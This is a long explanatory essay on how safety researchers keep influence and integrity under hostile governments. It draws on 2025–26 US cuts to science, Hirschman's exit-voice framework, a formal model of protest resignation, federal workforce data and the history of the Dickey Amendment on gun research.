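# How safety researchers keep influence when governments turn against their agenda

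## What a hostile government does to researchers and how they can respond

Safety research is the study of how a substance, product or technology causes harm and how to prevent it. Epidemiologists study tobacco and firearms, climate scientists study greenhouse gases, and a younger field of computer scientists and policy analysts studies artificial intelligence. Much of this work supports regulation, because evidence that something kills people is a reason to limit it. The work also depends heavily on government support, all of which researchers can lose in one election. Governments pay for a large share of the research, hold much of the data, choose whose advice to hear and turn findings into rules.

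A hostile government here means one that uses its power over money, jobs, publication or wording to weaken a line of research or its effect on policy. A government that cuts off evidence, or the people who produce it, is hostile, but one that only rejects advice is not, because elected officials may weigh the same evidence and choose differently. AI safety researchers in the United States faced this problem in 2025, when the government removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI testing centre. Climate scientists and public health researchers had faced it decades earlier, and most of what anyone knows about how to respond comes from their experience.

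### Money, data, access and authority

The second Trump administration, in office since January 2025, has taken staff, money, data, access and authority from US science. *The State of the Science 1 Year On* (2026), a review by Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports that the government fired hundreds of staff early on from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. Its chapter on universities reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides roughly a quarter of federal money for basic research at universities, terminated thousands of existing grants and made 20% fewer new ones. Researchers also lost data, or the support that kept data current, as with the government's record of billion-dollar weather disasters and the Sea Ice Index. They lost some access to government when the Department of Energy decided to fold six scientific advisory panels into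 one committee. In August 2025, President Trump shifted authority over funding to senior political appointees by ordering them to review and approve new funding programmes and grant applications.

Budget totals don't show most of this. Flavelle (2026), in *How Trump Is Dismantling America's Scientific Research Machine*, a New York Times examination, puts federal research spending at about $200 billion this year, roughly what earlier administrations spent. Congress helped keep it there. Trump asked lawmakers to halve spending on NASA's science programmes, and they mostly left it unchanged, according to Government Executive (2026), a news outlet for federal managers. But the administration could still cancel individual grants after Congress had voted the money, and it did so at NSF and at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of medical research. A government can also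 deplete the staff working in a field it says it supports. Flavelle found depleted staffs at agencies working on the administration's declared priorities, including artificial intelligence.

These methods are older than this administration. *What Motivates Bureaucrats* (Golden, 2000) studies career officials (permanent employees rather than political appointees) at four federal agencies under Ronald Reagan. It describes a strategy that Richard Nixon devised and Reagan took much further. The president picks appointees for their ideology and places them well below cabinet level, where they can closely watch the permanent staff. His budget office tells each agency what it will receive and what to cut, which makes it harder for the agency to appeal to Congress. A separate review office checks every proposed rule against the president's programme. Its first director under Reagan said that officials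 might fool their own agency heads but had "no chance in Hades" of capturing his reviewers. Appointees can also transfer or demote people they consider uncooperative, or give staff isolated tasks without telling them the overall plan.

That last technique makes it hard for a researcher to object in time, because someone who sees only one piece of a plan may not know what her analysis is for.

### Five things a government may object to

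Governments seldom state exactly what they dislike about a body of research. The possibilities come down to five.

- The vocabulary: in February 2025 NSF staff searched thousands of existing projects for keywords that might conflict with executive orders on gender and diversity, an early case of the banned word lists that spread through federal science.
- The findings: in April 2025 the government cancelled funding for the next National Climate Assessment, the official account of how climate change affects the country, and released the scientists working on it.
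- The regulation that would follow: the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has proposed to stop collecting greenhouse gas reports, much as Congress in 1996 used the Dickey Amendment to bar its public health agency from spending injury-research money to promote gun control.
- The people, meaning their party, their employer or their donors: academics who study misinformation came under pressure as individuals in 2025, and some left their positions.
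- The institution itself: in December 2025 the administration announced that it would dismantle the National Center for Atmospheric Research.

Eos is the source for the events of 2025, but the sorting is an interpretation, and some events could fit under more than one heading. The sorting matters because each objection has a different remedy. New wording can address an objection to vocabulary, but officials who distrust a researcher because of who used to employ her will still distrust her work if she calls it "security". An objection to findings is worse because only a different result would satisfy the officials, and a researcher who starts by softening the summary may end up changing the conclusion. If officials object to regulation, it can help to separate the measurement from the recommendation, though a government that understands the link may attack the measurement. If they target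 an institution, the work may survive by moving elsewhere.

At first, researchers can't easily tell whether officials object to a project's language or to something else about it. The NSF screening began with words that touched on gender and diversity, and by spring the reviews had spread to awards on climate change, environmental justice and misinformation. A climate scientist who removed the flagged words from her abstract in February would have passed the first screen, but her project would still have faced the later reviews. One practical test is whether officials still cancel projects after researchers have changed the language, which would show that they were objecting to something else.

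The government has a case, mostly about its staff. The America First Policy Institute's *Tales From the Swamp*, based on interviews with appointees from Trump's first term, accuses many career employees of withholding information, deliberately delaying priorities, leaking and refusing to carry out policies. On this view, their resistance undermines democratic accountability because voters do not choose them. The principle is sound, and many career officials share it. But the evidence comes from one side of the dispute, and it does not show that open argument conflicts with obedience. Golden found that staff in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division under Reagan, and at the EPA in his second term, argued freely with appointees before a decision and carried it out afterwards.

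### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for these choices in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When a firm's products get worse, customers can stop buying, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Members of an organisation they think is in decline can likewise resign or stay and press for change. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people in place when leaving would otherwise look better.

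A small calculation makes the logic plain. Suppose a government scientist values her job as it now stands at *S* and her best alternative at *E*. A successful protest would improve the job by *G*, it succeeds with probability *p*, and protesting costs her *c* in time, stress and risk. Staying to protest beats leaving when

*S* + *pG* − *c* > *E*.

Loyalty adds to the left-hand side, so as the job gets worse and *S* falls, a loyal employee holds out longer than an indifferent one, and during that time she has a reason to speak up. The threat of exit works through *p*. Managers who would suffer from losing her have a reason to listen, so the same complaint carries more weight from someone who could plausibly leave than from someone who can't.

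Staying to protest must also be better than staying quiet, which requires *pG* to exceed *c*. A hostile government can raise *c* by punishing dissent and lower *p* by ignoring it, until protest is no longer worthwhile and researchers can only choose between staying quiet and leaving.

A hostile government can also take away the leverage researchers get from threatening to resign, which works only on an employer who wants them to stay. Kucinskas and Zylan report in *Civil servant exodus* that about 154,000 federal workers accepted the second Trump administration's offer to pay them for resigning. Use of the offer varied widely between agencies. The American Institute of Physics found that it accounted for 63% of departures from NASA in 2025, but for only about 80 of the more than 700 departures from NIST, the standards agency where the government had set up its AI testing centre. A specialist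 nobody else can replace may still have some leverage if the appointees above her want the work done.

Loyalty complicates this calculation because people can be loyal to an agency or to its purpose. The sociologists Kucinskas and Zylan interviewed dozens of federal civil servants during Trump's first term. Around 80% described a conflict between their own values, their professional standards and what political leaders expected of them, a position Kucinskas and Zylan call a "loyalty trap". Over a quarter eventually left the government. They also cite Elizabeth Hoffman's study, which found that workers at an employee-owned food distributor, who were strongly committed to the company and its mission, mentioned quitting over grievances more often than workers at a conventional firm. People who are attached to a mission can leave sooner once they conclude that the organisation has dropped it.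 That may be true of many safety researchers, who often took a government job to work on safety.

Hirschman later came to think he had underrated voice. In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he recalled treating exit as generally costless and voice as expensive, and argued that the cost of voice can turn into a benefit. Some people want to take part in a protest, so for them the cost of voice, *c*, may be negative. His original assumption about exit also fits government scientists badly, because those who leave can lose a pension and access to data that no other employer holds.

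Four responses follow from this scheme, two of them with some adjustment.

Open dissent, the plainest form of voice, means criticising the government's treatment of evidence under one's own name while still employed or funded by it. Exit means resigning or giving up government money. A researcher can do this quietly, but explaining the reasons in public makes it partly voice as well.

Accommodation means complying with a government's demands to keep a post, a budget or access. Golden's interviews suggest that officials comply for different reasons, even if all of them look loyal from outside. She reserved "loyalty" for officials who carried out policies because they agreed with them or believed that civil servants had a duty to do so. She added a fourth category, "neglect", for people who went along because they had no strong views or had too much to lose by resisting. Researchers who accommodate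 a hostile government will often fall under "neglect".

Reframing means describing the same work in terms the government accepts, such as security or resilience. It has no counterpart in Hirschman's book. The researcher stays and raises no objection, and if the reframing is honest, only the description changes. Each case needs to be checked to see whether the work has changed too.

### Influence and integrity

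These responses need to be judged on both influence and integrity, because a response can do well on one and badly on the other. Researchers have influence when their findings traceably affect what a government or another powerful body decides. They have integrity when they report what the evidence shows, including unwelcome results, even under pressure.

Both definitions are deliberately narrow. A job, a grant or a committee seat may help a researcher gain influence, but it does not count as influence. Similarly, not every concession to a government damages integrity. In 2025 Columbia University agreed to pay $200 million and change its hiring and admissions practices, and the government restored $400 million in research funding. Harvard rejected a similar list of demands, lost access to more than $2 billion in grants, sued, and won in September. As Eos describes them, neither dispute was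 about altering a scientific result, so they do not show that Columbia lost its integrity and Harvard kept it. Columbia did give up some independence, which is a real but different loss. It is not yet clear from the restored funding whether anyone in power acted on the research it paid for.

Two better examples come from government employees. Tim Cook, an official in the Civil Rights Division under Reagan, resigned and sent his resignation letter to the Washington Post and the New York Times. Golden credits the letter with drawing public attention to how the division was handling a law on the rights of people in institutions, and with leading to congressional hearings. At NIH, employees protested publicly in 2025 against political interference. They kept their integrity, but *A year after sounding the alarm* (Newhouse, 2026) reports their own bleak assessment that they did not get what they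 asked for. Staff also warned that further overhauls are likely.

| | Influence kept | Influence lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Integrity kept** | Cook resigns, publishes his reasons, and Congress holds hearings | NIH staff protest in public and a year later find political control entrenched |
| **Integrity lost** | Hypothetical: an adviser softens a risk estimate and still helps to set the safety limit | Hypothetical: a laboratory buries an unwelcome result and loses its grant anyway |

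The bottom row is hypothetical because people who shade their findings to keep access rarely say so, and an outsider who sees only the final document may be unable to tell. This probably makes accommodation look cleaner in the historical record than it was. It could also hide cases where a small concession had a large effect on policy, which would matter to a researcher weighing the same bargain.

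### How far to trust case histories

Nearly all the evidence on these strategies consists of cases like Cook's, and cases mislead in some predictable ways.

People remember successes, such as a resignation that led to hearings, while resignations that led to nothing go unrecorded outside personnel files. Surveys reach more people but have a similar selection problem. The American Society of Naturalists' *A technical report on the impacts of federal policies* (2026) documents lost jobs, lost access to data and censored scientific terms among ecologists, evolutionary biologists and marine scientists. The organisers invited tens of thousands of people and almost 1,000 answered, a response rate of at most about 5%. Those who had suffered most may well have been more likely to reply, so the survey is good evidence that these harms occurred but poor evidence of how common they were.

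Researchers also choose their own strategies, and those who dissent openly tend to be better protected, because they have tenure, savings, a famous name or an offer from elsewhere. If they fare better than colleagues who kept quiet, the protection may explain both the dissent and the outcome. The same goes for institutions. Harvard is the richest university in the country and could pay for a long lawsuit, so its victory is weak evidence that a small research centre should refuse the same demands.

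The strategy may also have had little to do with the result. Under Anne Gorsuch, Reagan's first EPA administrator, policy moved in the direction the president wanted. In Reagan's second term, under William Ruckelshaus and then Lee Thomas, Golden found a free exchange of ideas between staff and appointees. The administrator had changed under the same president, and neither keeping quiet nor leaking to the press need have caused that change. Even so, a career official who had kept quiet through the Gorsuch years and a colleague who had leaked could each have concluded that their own strategy worked.

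Outside intervention also makes it hard to tell how much researchers' own strategies helped in recent years. Flavelle judges that the damage to American science would have been far deeper if courts had not curbed the campaign against universities and lawmakers of both parties had not rejected the budget cuts. Most researchers did nothing to bring this about, but a small group at the University of California, Berkeley, sued over their own cancelled grants and won a ruling in June 2025. Their case is among the most direct links between a strategy and a result on this subject.

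Larger datasets have not settled the matter. In *Bureaucratic responses to antibureaucratic administrations*, Lowery and Rusbult tried to get beyond "speculation and anecdote" by testing a general model of how dissatisfied officials respond, using federal employee surveys from 1979 and 1980. Reagan took office in January 1981, so the surveys can show what employees were disposed to do but not what they did under him. Other political scientists have measured whether agencies' policies changed after a new appointee arrived, but not how individual officials behaved. Golden interviewed the officials but acknowledged that her approach could not measure how far policy changed. Judging officials' influence requires evidence of how they behaved, how policy changed, and whether the two were linked.

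The most weight should therefore go to cases with a short, documented path from a researcher's action to a government's decision, such as a letter followed by a hearing on its subject, or a lawsuit followed by a restored grant. A claim that a field survived because its members were patient or brave needs a comparison with people in the same position who acted differently, and that comparison rarely exists.

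## Deciding whether to stay in a government post

A scientist whose agency turns against her work must first decide whether to stay, because she can comply, reword or dissent from the inside only while she has the job. Hirschman's scheme compares leaving with complaining, but it omits the discomfort of carrying out a policy she thinks is wrong and the chance that the next election will bring in someone better. Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020), in *Quitting in Protest*, include both in a formal model of a president and a career official.

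### How the model works

Policies in the model are points on a line, with current policy at zero. For a safety agency, stricter rules are to the right and looser ones to the left. The official's ideal policy, *b*, is to the right of zero. A friendly president also wants to move right, to *r*, and a hostile one wants to move left, to *ℓ*. A new policy *x* is worth *b* − |*b* − *x*| to the official, which is how much closer it brings policy to her ideal. Current policy is therefore worth zero to her, and anything a hostile president wants is worth less than zero.

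There are two periods with an election between them, and each period runs as follows.

1. The president and the official each decide how hard to work on a proposal. Effort *e*, between 0 and 1, costs *e*² and produces a workable proposal with probability *e*.
2. The president chooses the final policy. If his own proposal worked, he adopts it. If it failed, he takes the official's, provided he likes it at least as much as current policy. Otherwise nothing changes.
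3. The official carries out the policy or quits. If she quits, someone who cares only about the wage replaces her, and the policy goes ahead anyway.

In Cameron and de Figueiredo's model, a bad policy hurts an official only if she helps to implement it. Quitting therefore cuts her loss from the policy to zero, giving her what they call "clean hands", but it also permanently ends her influence over policy.

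The model is easiest to solve backwards. In the second and last period, the official has nothing to wait for, so she quits whenever the president imposes something worse than current policy. In the first period, she must also consider what the job might be worth after the election. This value, *V*, is the probability of a friendly president multiplied by what serving under him would be worth to her. Serving under another hostile president is worth nothing, since he would reject any proposal she liked and she would quit if he imposed his own. She therefore quits in the first period if her loss from carrying out the policy would exceed *V*.

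### Two reasons to stay

Cameron and de Figueiredo call one reason for staying "wait them out". In their model, an official under a hostile president stays if the value of keeping her post outweighs the harm of helping carry out his policy. She is more likely to stay when a friendly successor is more probable and the policy is less extreme.

The other reason, "I can make a difference", applies to an official under a friendly president who goes too far. If he wants to move policy more than twice as far as she does, his policy leaves her worse off than no change at all. She may still stay, hoping that next time a friendly president will fail to produce a plan of his own and take her milder one. Very few officials in the model stay for this reason, only those for whom the president's policy is barely worse than the current one. The model doesn't support this reason for staying under a hostile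 president. Policies in the model lie on a single line, so the official and a hostile president cannot agree on any change, and she waits without making proposals.

The model's main result is that moderates leave and extremists stay. Both lose the same amount under a hostile policy, but the extremist expects to gain more from a friendly successor. With *r* at 0.75, as in Cameron and de Figueiredo's figures, their formulas imply that a friendly presidency is worth about 0.006 to an official whose ideal point is 0.25, and about 0.50 to one whose ideal point is 1.5 or beyond. The moderate gains little because she is nearly content with current policy. If the election odds are even, the extremist will tolerate a hostile policy as far away as 0.25, while the moderate will quit over anything beyond about 0.003.

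"Extremist" here only means someone who wants policy to be far from where it is now. In a safety agency, that may be a scientist who thinks the present limits are far too weak. After the presidency has changed parties a few times, the agency has lost its moderates and kept the extremists and the indifferent. A hostile president has little reason to mind, because the officials who quit were not helping him, but the next friendly president has to develop policy almost alone.

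### A worked illustration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official who stays loses 10 units of value by carrying out a hostile policy now, but gains 30 if a friendlier successor takes over. Leaving is worth zero. If the chance of that successor is *p*, staying is better than leaving when 30*p* > 10, so *p* must exceed one third. This threshold changes a lot under different assumptions.

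| Change to the illustration | Staying pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Complicity costs 20 | 67% |
| The successor makes staying worth only 15 | 67% |
| She pays the cost of 10 every year for two years | 67% |
| She pays the cost of 10 every year for three years | 100%, so never |
| She pays once, but the successor is three years away and she discounts the future by 10% a year | 46% |
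| She pays once, but for three years she has a 20% chance each year of losing the job | 65% |
| She can do work worth 4 in the meantime | 20% |

The decision depends largely on whether complicity is a single act, such as signing one report, or a condition of the job. A one-time harm of 10 is acceptable even with fairly modest odds of success, but if the same harm recurs every year, a three-year wait is not worthwhile. The risk of losing the job during the wait has also grown. *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) describes an executive order of January 2025 that created a category of policy staff whom agencies can remove more easily. An official in that category who plans to wait until 2029 may be removed before then.

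The successor could also be a new agency head under the same president, as when Ruckelshaus replaced Gorsuch at the EPA under Reagan, so *p* should include the chance of a better agency head. Cameron and de Figueiredo also note that officials can wait more easily when Congress can block a president's more extreme policies.

### Where the assumptions fail

The model's least realistic assumption may be that quitting never changes policy. Tim Cook's published letter led to hearings, and resignations have sometimes affected decisions that were not yet final. Rudesill (2025), in *Executive Autocracy Versus Professional Ethics*, cites former Justice Department officials' account of threatening a mass resignation in January 2021, when Trump was considering a new acting attorney general who backed his claims of election fraud. Trump dropped the idea. Rudesill also cites the resignation letters of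 New York prosecutors who refused in 2025 to drop a corruption case against the city's mayor, Eric Adams, though the department had the case dismissed anyway.

Timing may explain part of the difference. Trump had not yet made the appointment, and he stood to lose much of the department's leadership at once. In the model, the official acts last, when she has nothing left to bargain with. Sheri Mecklenburg, another federal prosecutor, was in roughly that position in 2026, when she retired "under protest" after a case had already collapsed. *Trauma, Not Dignity* (Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh, 2026) quotes her retirement letter, in which she publicly accused her politically appointed boss of pushing the prosecution over her objections.

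Even a small chance of success makes leaving more valuable. If a public resignation had a 20% chance of reversing a policy, and she valued the reversal at 40, leaving would be worth 8 instead of zero. Staying would then be the better choice only if *p* exceeded 60%.

The model also excludes sabotage, so an official who stays carries out the policy in full. Cameron and de Figueiredo consider sabotage complex enough to need its own analysis. Trump's first-term appointees believed that some career staff delayed or withheld work, and an official who planned to do so would find staying more attractive than the model implies. A researcher who wants to keep her integrity can't count the chance to sabotage a policy as a benefit, because hiding or slowing results to frustrate it also distorts the evidence.

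Placing all policy on a single scale is a more serious problem for scientists, because a hostile president and an official may disagree about regulation and still both want a reliable test method, a working satellite or a storm warning. If they do, the official can do useful work now, and the last row of the table applies.

Finally, the model treats quitting as permanent, but an official with a better chance of returning gains less by waiting inside. The evidence on whether people would return is mixed. *‘Exit survey’ of former feds finds fears of civil service politicization* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that many people who left would go back to their agencies. But in a survey covered by CBS News' *Federal workers sour on government work, decrying eroding job security*, nearly two-thirds of current and retired government workers said they would not re-enter public service. Even people willing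 to return would need a friendlier government to reopen the posts.

### Who leaves in practice

*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) examined whether elections drive career officials out, using the personnel records of about 3.5 million civilian employees outside the defence departments from 1988 to 2011. Among the roughly 7,000 most senior career managers, an estimated 7.7% left in an ordinary year and 9.3% in a president's first year, a difference of about 110 people.

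Bolton and colleagues also used expert ratings to sort agencies into liberal, moderate and conservative. Senior managers left more often when they worked in a liberal agency under a Republican president or a conservative agency under a Democrat. The gap in departure rates peaked at 1.7 percentage points in the third year of a presidency, then disappeared. The researchers suggest that appointees may have come to trust the staff, or that the people most at odds with the president had already left.

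Together, these pressures had a noticeable but limited effect. An agency that shared the president's outlook and ranked high among his priorities would lose 19.75% of its senior managers over three years with no change of president. An agency with the opposite outlook and a low priority would lose 25.85% over three years that included a change of president. That is 31% higher, but about three-quarters of the managers would still stay. In the grades just below them, departures fell slightly in a president's first year, perhaps because people were waiting to apply for the jobs their bosses had left. So the replacement for a senior scientist who quits may be an ambitious deputy who cares about the work, rather than the indifferent one in the model.

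Bolton and colleagues rated agencies, not individuals, so none of this shows whether moderates leave first. Fenizia and Makridis come closer for 2025 by using a Gallup panel to compare federal employees with similar state and local government workers. Federal workers' job satisfaction fell by about 0.4 standard deviations in the second quarter, and the share looking for other work rose by about eight percentage points early in the year before returning to normal. Morale dropped a lot among Democrats and Independents but little among Republicans, yet they found no partisan difference in who left.

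That result counts against the simple view that the president's opponents quit, but it doesn't refute the model. Party labels can't separate a moderate from an extremist on the same side, and most federal workers never handle policy. The model's prediction is also somewhat fragile, because it assumes that each further step away from an official's ideal policy does her the same harm. Bolton and colleagues use squared distance in their own account of what officials want, and on that measure a hostile policy hurts an extremist more than a moderate. The extremist also gains more from a friendly president, so who leaves first would depend on the specific values in the model.

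Job prospects may influence the decision to stay as much as ideology does. *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service* (Bertelli and Lewis, 2013) analysed a survey of federal executives from 2007 and 2008 and found that those with skills specific to their agency were less inclined to leave, while those with outside job options were generally more inclined to. A safety researcher whom companies and universities want to hire will find it easier to leave than a colleague who has spent twenty years running one government dataset, whatever either thinks of the president.

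There is less evidence on where people go. *Where federal workers landed after Trump's purge* (Axios, January 2026) noted that no data showed exactly where the more than 300,000 departed employees had ended up. *Quitting in Protest, but to Where?*, a study presented at a conference in April 2026, uses LinkedIn data to follow federal employees who left around changes of president. Those motivated by policy moved disproportionately to non-profits, where they continued to influence policy. This undercuts the assumption that officials who leave lose all influence. If outside work were worth 5 to the official in the illustration, staying would be the better choice only if *p* exceeded one half. The success of those who leave also depends on more than finding a job.

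### How many scientists left in 2025 and 2026

*Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, gives the fullest official count for 2025. About 378,000 people left the 22 large agencies it covers and 127,000 joined, and total staff fell by 11%. Most agencies that fund or carry out research lost a larger share of their staff. Staff fell by 32% at NSF, 29% at the Department of Energy, 24% at the EPA, 21% at NASA and 20% at the Department of Health and Human Services.

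Those totals include accountants and administrators. For scientists, the best figure comes from the journal *Science*'s analysis of government personnel data. According to an excerpt in beSpacific's *U.S. government has lost more than 10,000 STEM PhDs*, 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left in 2025, or 14% of those employed at the end of 2024. Another excerpt, in Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026), covers 14 research agencies where departures outnumbered hires by 11 to one, for a net loss of 4,224 PhDs. More than 1,100 left NIH, compared with 421 the year before.

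*Ask a Scientist* (Michaels, 2026), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, gives a much larger loss of nearly 95,000 "science employees". *Cuts trigger scientific brain drain as Trump reshapes government* (Bogardus, 2026) cites a count by the Partnership for Public Service, which found that staffing at the leading research agencies had fallen by more than 117,000. Both figures cover far more than staff with doctorates, so they don't contradict the count in *Science*.

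The rush of departures had largely ended by 2026. Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, found that from January to August people left the government at about the usual rate, while hiring was about a quarter below normal. Lawyers were an exception, quitting at nearly twice their highest rate before 2025.

The 2025 figures don't show how many people left in protest. GAO classed 83% of departures as retirements or resignations and only 2% as layoffs. But the email that offered employees paid leave in return for resigning also warned that most agencies would probably shrink, and Moynihan and colleagues argue that many of these resignations were coerced. The head of the government's personnel office called the programme humane and voluntary. Each description probably fits some of the people who took the offer, but the personnel records don't show which.

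### What to settle in advance

An official deciding whether to stay can try to name a decision due in the next year that her findings could affect, such as a standard or an exposure limit, and the person who will make it. If she can't name such a decision, her case for staying depends entirely on a change in leadership, and she should estimate the probability of that change.

She also needs to ask who would take the post. Cameron and de Figueiredo assume that someone always does, but in 2025 usually nobody did. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports an analysis of how many leavers agencies had replaced. The personnel office disputed the findings and pointed out that, on the same figures, about 85% of the departures had gone unfilled. A scientist who maintains a dataset or a testing programme may therefore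 be deciding whether it continues. Persuasion's *Don’t Quit, You Wavering Bureaucrat* extends the point to the whole civil service, which could take generations to restore. This argument for staying has force, but it could justify staying indefinitely, because one can always imagine someone worse in the job.

For that reason she should decide what she will not sign before anyone asks her to sign it. If she weighs each request as it comes, she can end up conceding more than staying is worth. Suppose the chance of a friendlier successor makes staying worth 10, and an appointee asks for a concession that means a loss of 3. She still gains by staying. The next request also means a loss of 3, and since she can't undo the first concession, she again gains by staying. After five requests she has given up 15 for something worth 10, even though each decision was right on its own. Written limits can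 prevent this if they are specific. She might refuse to put her name to a summary that omits a result likely to change the reader's conclusion, or to an analysis whose purpose nobody will explain to her. A trusted colleague with a copy of these limits will notice if she starts revising them.

Finally, a researcher needs to settle when to review her decision, because the right answer can change while the policy stays the same. Suppose she counts each year of complicity as 4 points against staying, and an even chance of a successor administration worth 30 points as 15 points in favor. In January 2025, with four years to go, the points against staying total 16, so she should leave. If she is still there in January 2027, the remaining two years count for only 8 points against, so she should stay. Events such as the arrival of a new agency head, a change in her job protections or the cancellation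 of the project she stayed for are also reasons to review the decision.

In early 2025, the US government set its staff a deadline for deciding whether to stay. In *The Forced Fork and the Choice to Stay*, Alex Snider, then at the General Services Administration, described official emails that invited staff to resign with a single click and implied that they might lose their jobs if they refused. An official who had already written down her conditions for staying could treat such an email as new evidence about her chances of keeping the job and check it against those conditions before the deadline.

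## Complying to keep a post or a budget

A researcher who stays under a hostile government will usually have to give something up, such as a line of research or a paragraph of advice. Sometimes the people asking for this are entitled to ask.

### Why giving way can be right

If nobody records a season's infections or sea temperatures, no later government can recover the measurements, even with more funding. An official who resigns gets the "clean hands" of the model described earlier, but the dataset she ran may end with her job. If she can save it by no longer recommending policies in public, that is probably a good bargain.

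Staying also matters in an emergency, when a government has little time to recruit and turns to people it already knows. It is unlikely to call in someone who denounced it a year earlier.

The democratic argument for complying is the hardest to answer. Elected representatives decide how to spend public money, and if they would rather fund research on heart disease than on shootings, a scientist may think them foolish but has no right to overrule them. Taxpayers who own guns can also reasonably object to paying officials to campaign against gun ownership. Gun Owners of America makes that complaint in *Stop Funding Anti Gun Research* about federal firearms studies, which it considers biased and politically motivated.

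But this argument applies only to what a government chooses to study and how it uses the results. A legislature can refuse to fund research on seat belts or ignore the findings, but it can't decide whether seat belts save lives. A researcher who changes that finding to please the legislature misleads voters too.

### Gun research after the Dickey Amendment

In 1996 Congress added a sentence to its annual spending bill that said no injury-prevention money at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* says Jay Dickey, a junior Republican congressman from Arkansas, inserted it with support from the National Rifle Association (NRA). Congress also cut the CDC's budget by exactly the amount the agency had been spending on firearm injury research, which The Politic's *The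 Right to Research* puts at $2.6 million.

The Dickey Amendment did not prohibit research. The CDC could still have counted shootings or studied whether keeping a gun at home changes the risk of suicide. According to Gun Owners of America, the agency now interprets the amendment as ruling out "political action or other activities designed to affect the passage" of specific gun laws. That interpretation permits nearly all epidemiology, yet the CDC mostly avoided gun research for more than two decades.

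CDC officials had some reason to be cautious. Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues write in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* that evidence linking gun ownership to health harms had prompted the amendment, and that it left officials and researchers unsure what they could study. A study can "promote" gun control just by finding that guns are dangerous. Officials who read only the amendment's wording would have concluded that Congress objected to campaigning, but the budget cut removed money for research, not advocacy, which suggested that Congress objected to the findings.

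A short calculation shows how such caution becomes anticipatory compliance, which means giving up more than a government has demanded for fear of what it might demand next. Suppose a study is worth *v* to an agency, and that funding it carries a probability *q* of retaliation costing *L*. The agency will fund the study only if

*v* > *qL*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study is worth 3 units to an agency and retaliation would do 100 units of harm. Officials protecting the agency will drop the study once they put the risk of retaliation above 3%. But if the study could prevent deaths, it may be worth 30 units to the public, which would then want the agency to accept a risk of up to 30%. When officials put the risk between 3% and 30%, they will abandon lawful research that would have left the country better off.

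They are also unlikely to discover the mistake. An agency learns what Congress will tolerate by funding something and seeing how Congress reacts. If it funds nothing, its estimate of *q* never improves, and each year without conflict looks like evidence that caution is working.

Politicians can make researchers fear losing their funding without passing a law. *The Chilling Effect* describes a 2003 attempt in the House to rescind five NIH grants, which failed by two votes. Members of Congress then questioned ten grants, but an aide sent NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. Congress had not cut anyone's funding, but the researchers on that list now had reason to worry about their next application.

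Supporters of gun research may have made the problem worse by calling the amendment a ban. Daniel Webster, who directed a gun policy centre at Johns Hopkins University, told Wexler in *Gun Shy* that this common belief was a misunderstanding. *The AMA Should Forget the Dickey Amendment — For Now* criticises the American Medical Association for repeating it and argues that the error could discourage the CDC from doing more.

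### What the CDC's withdrawal cost

The best-known measure of the damage is a 2017 study by David Stark and Nigam Shah in the medical journal *JAMA*. They used the number of deaths from each of 30 leading causes to predict how much research funding and how many publications that cause would attract (The Trace, 2017). For gun violence, the model predicted $1.4 billion in funding over roughly a decade from 2004. The actual figure was $22 million, or 1.6% of the prediction (quoted in MPR News, 2017). Researchers published 1,738 papers on gun violence, 4.5% of the 38,897 predicted.

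Those numbers show that the field was very small, but not that the Dickey Amendment was the only reason. The model uses deaths to predict funding, but *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* found a correlation of only 0.16 between the two. Tobacco research, for example, received less than a tenth of what the government spent on research into sexual behaviour. The same study found no federal grants for firearms research from 2010 to 2014. But the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, awarded nearly $2 million for it in 2014, so such counts evidently depend on the search terms.

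Timing is better evidence against the amendment. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found that publications began a decade-long decline in the late 1990s or early 2000s in every discipline it examined.

John Lott, an economist who runs the Crime Prevention Research Center, disputes that the NRA prevented gun research. In *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms* (Lott, 2019), he told a House subcommittee that this claim was an "article of faith". He is right that gun research never stopped. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* notes that the National Institute of Justice kept paying for gun studies after 1996. But criminal justice research mostly concerns deterrence and investigation, while public health researchers look more at social conditions and prevention. The CDC's withdrawal therefore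 changed which questions researchers could get funding to study, as well as how many.

Restoring the funding took 24 years. By 2012 Dickey had changed his mind, and Countable's *Why Won't The Feds Research Gun Violence?* quotes his article calling for research into preventing firearm injuries. In 2013, after the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama directed the CDC and NIH to study gun violence. In response, NIH funded three studies explicitly about firearm injury, but Congress still gave the CDC no dedicated money. In 2018 lawmakers kept the amendment but stated in an accompanying report that it did not forbid research. They provided $25 million for that research in the 2020 budget, which President Trump signed.

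That funding has survived but hasn't grown. In 2025 the House proposed eliminating it, according to Giffords (2025), a group that campaigns against gun violence, while a Senate committee voted with bipartisan support to keep it. In 2026 Congress settled on $12.5 million each for the CDC and NIH. The total is about a fifth of the yearly amount that Stark and Shah's model implies.

The 2027 figure was still undecided in the autumn. The House committee had approved its health spending bill on a party-line vote, which left the bill's prospects uncertain, according to the Association for Clinical and Translational Science's *News from the Hill* (2026). Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, expected Congress to reject for a second year the administration's plan to reorganise the health department. Neither account establishes what will happen to gun research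 funding.

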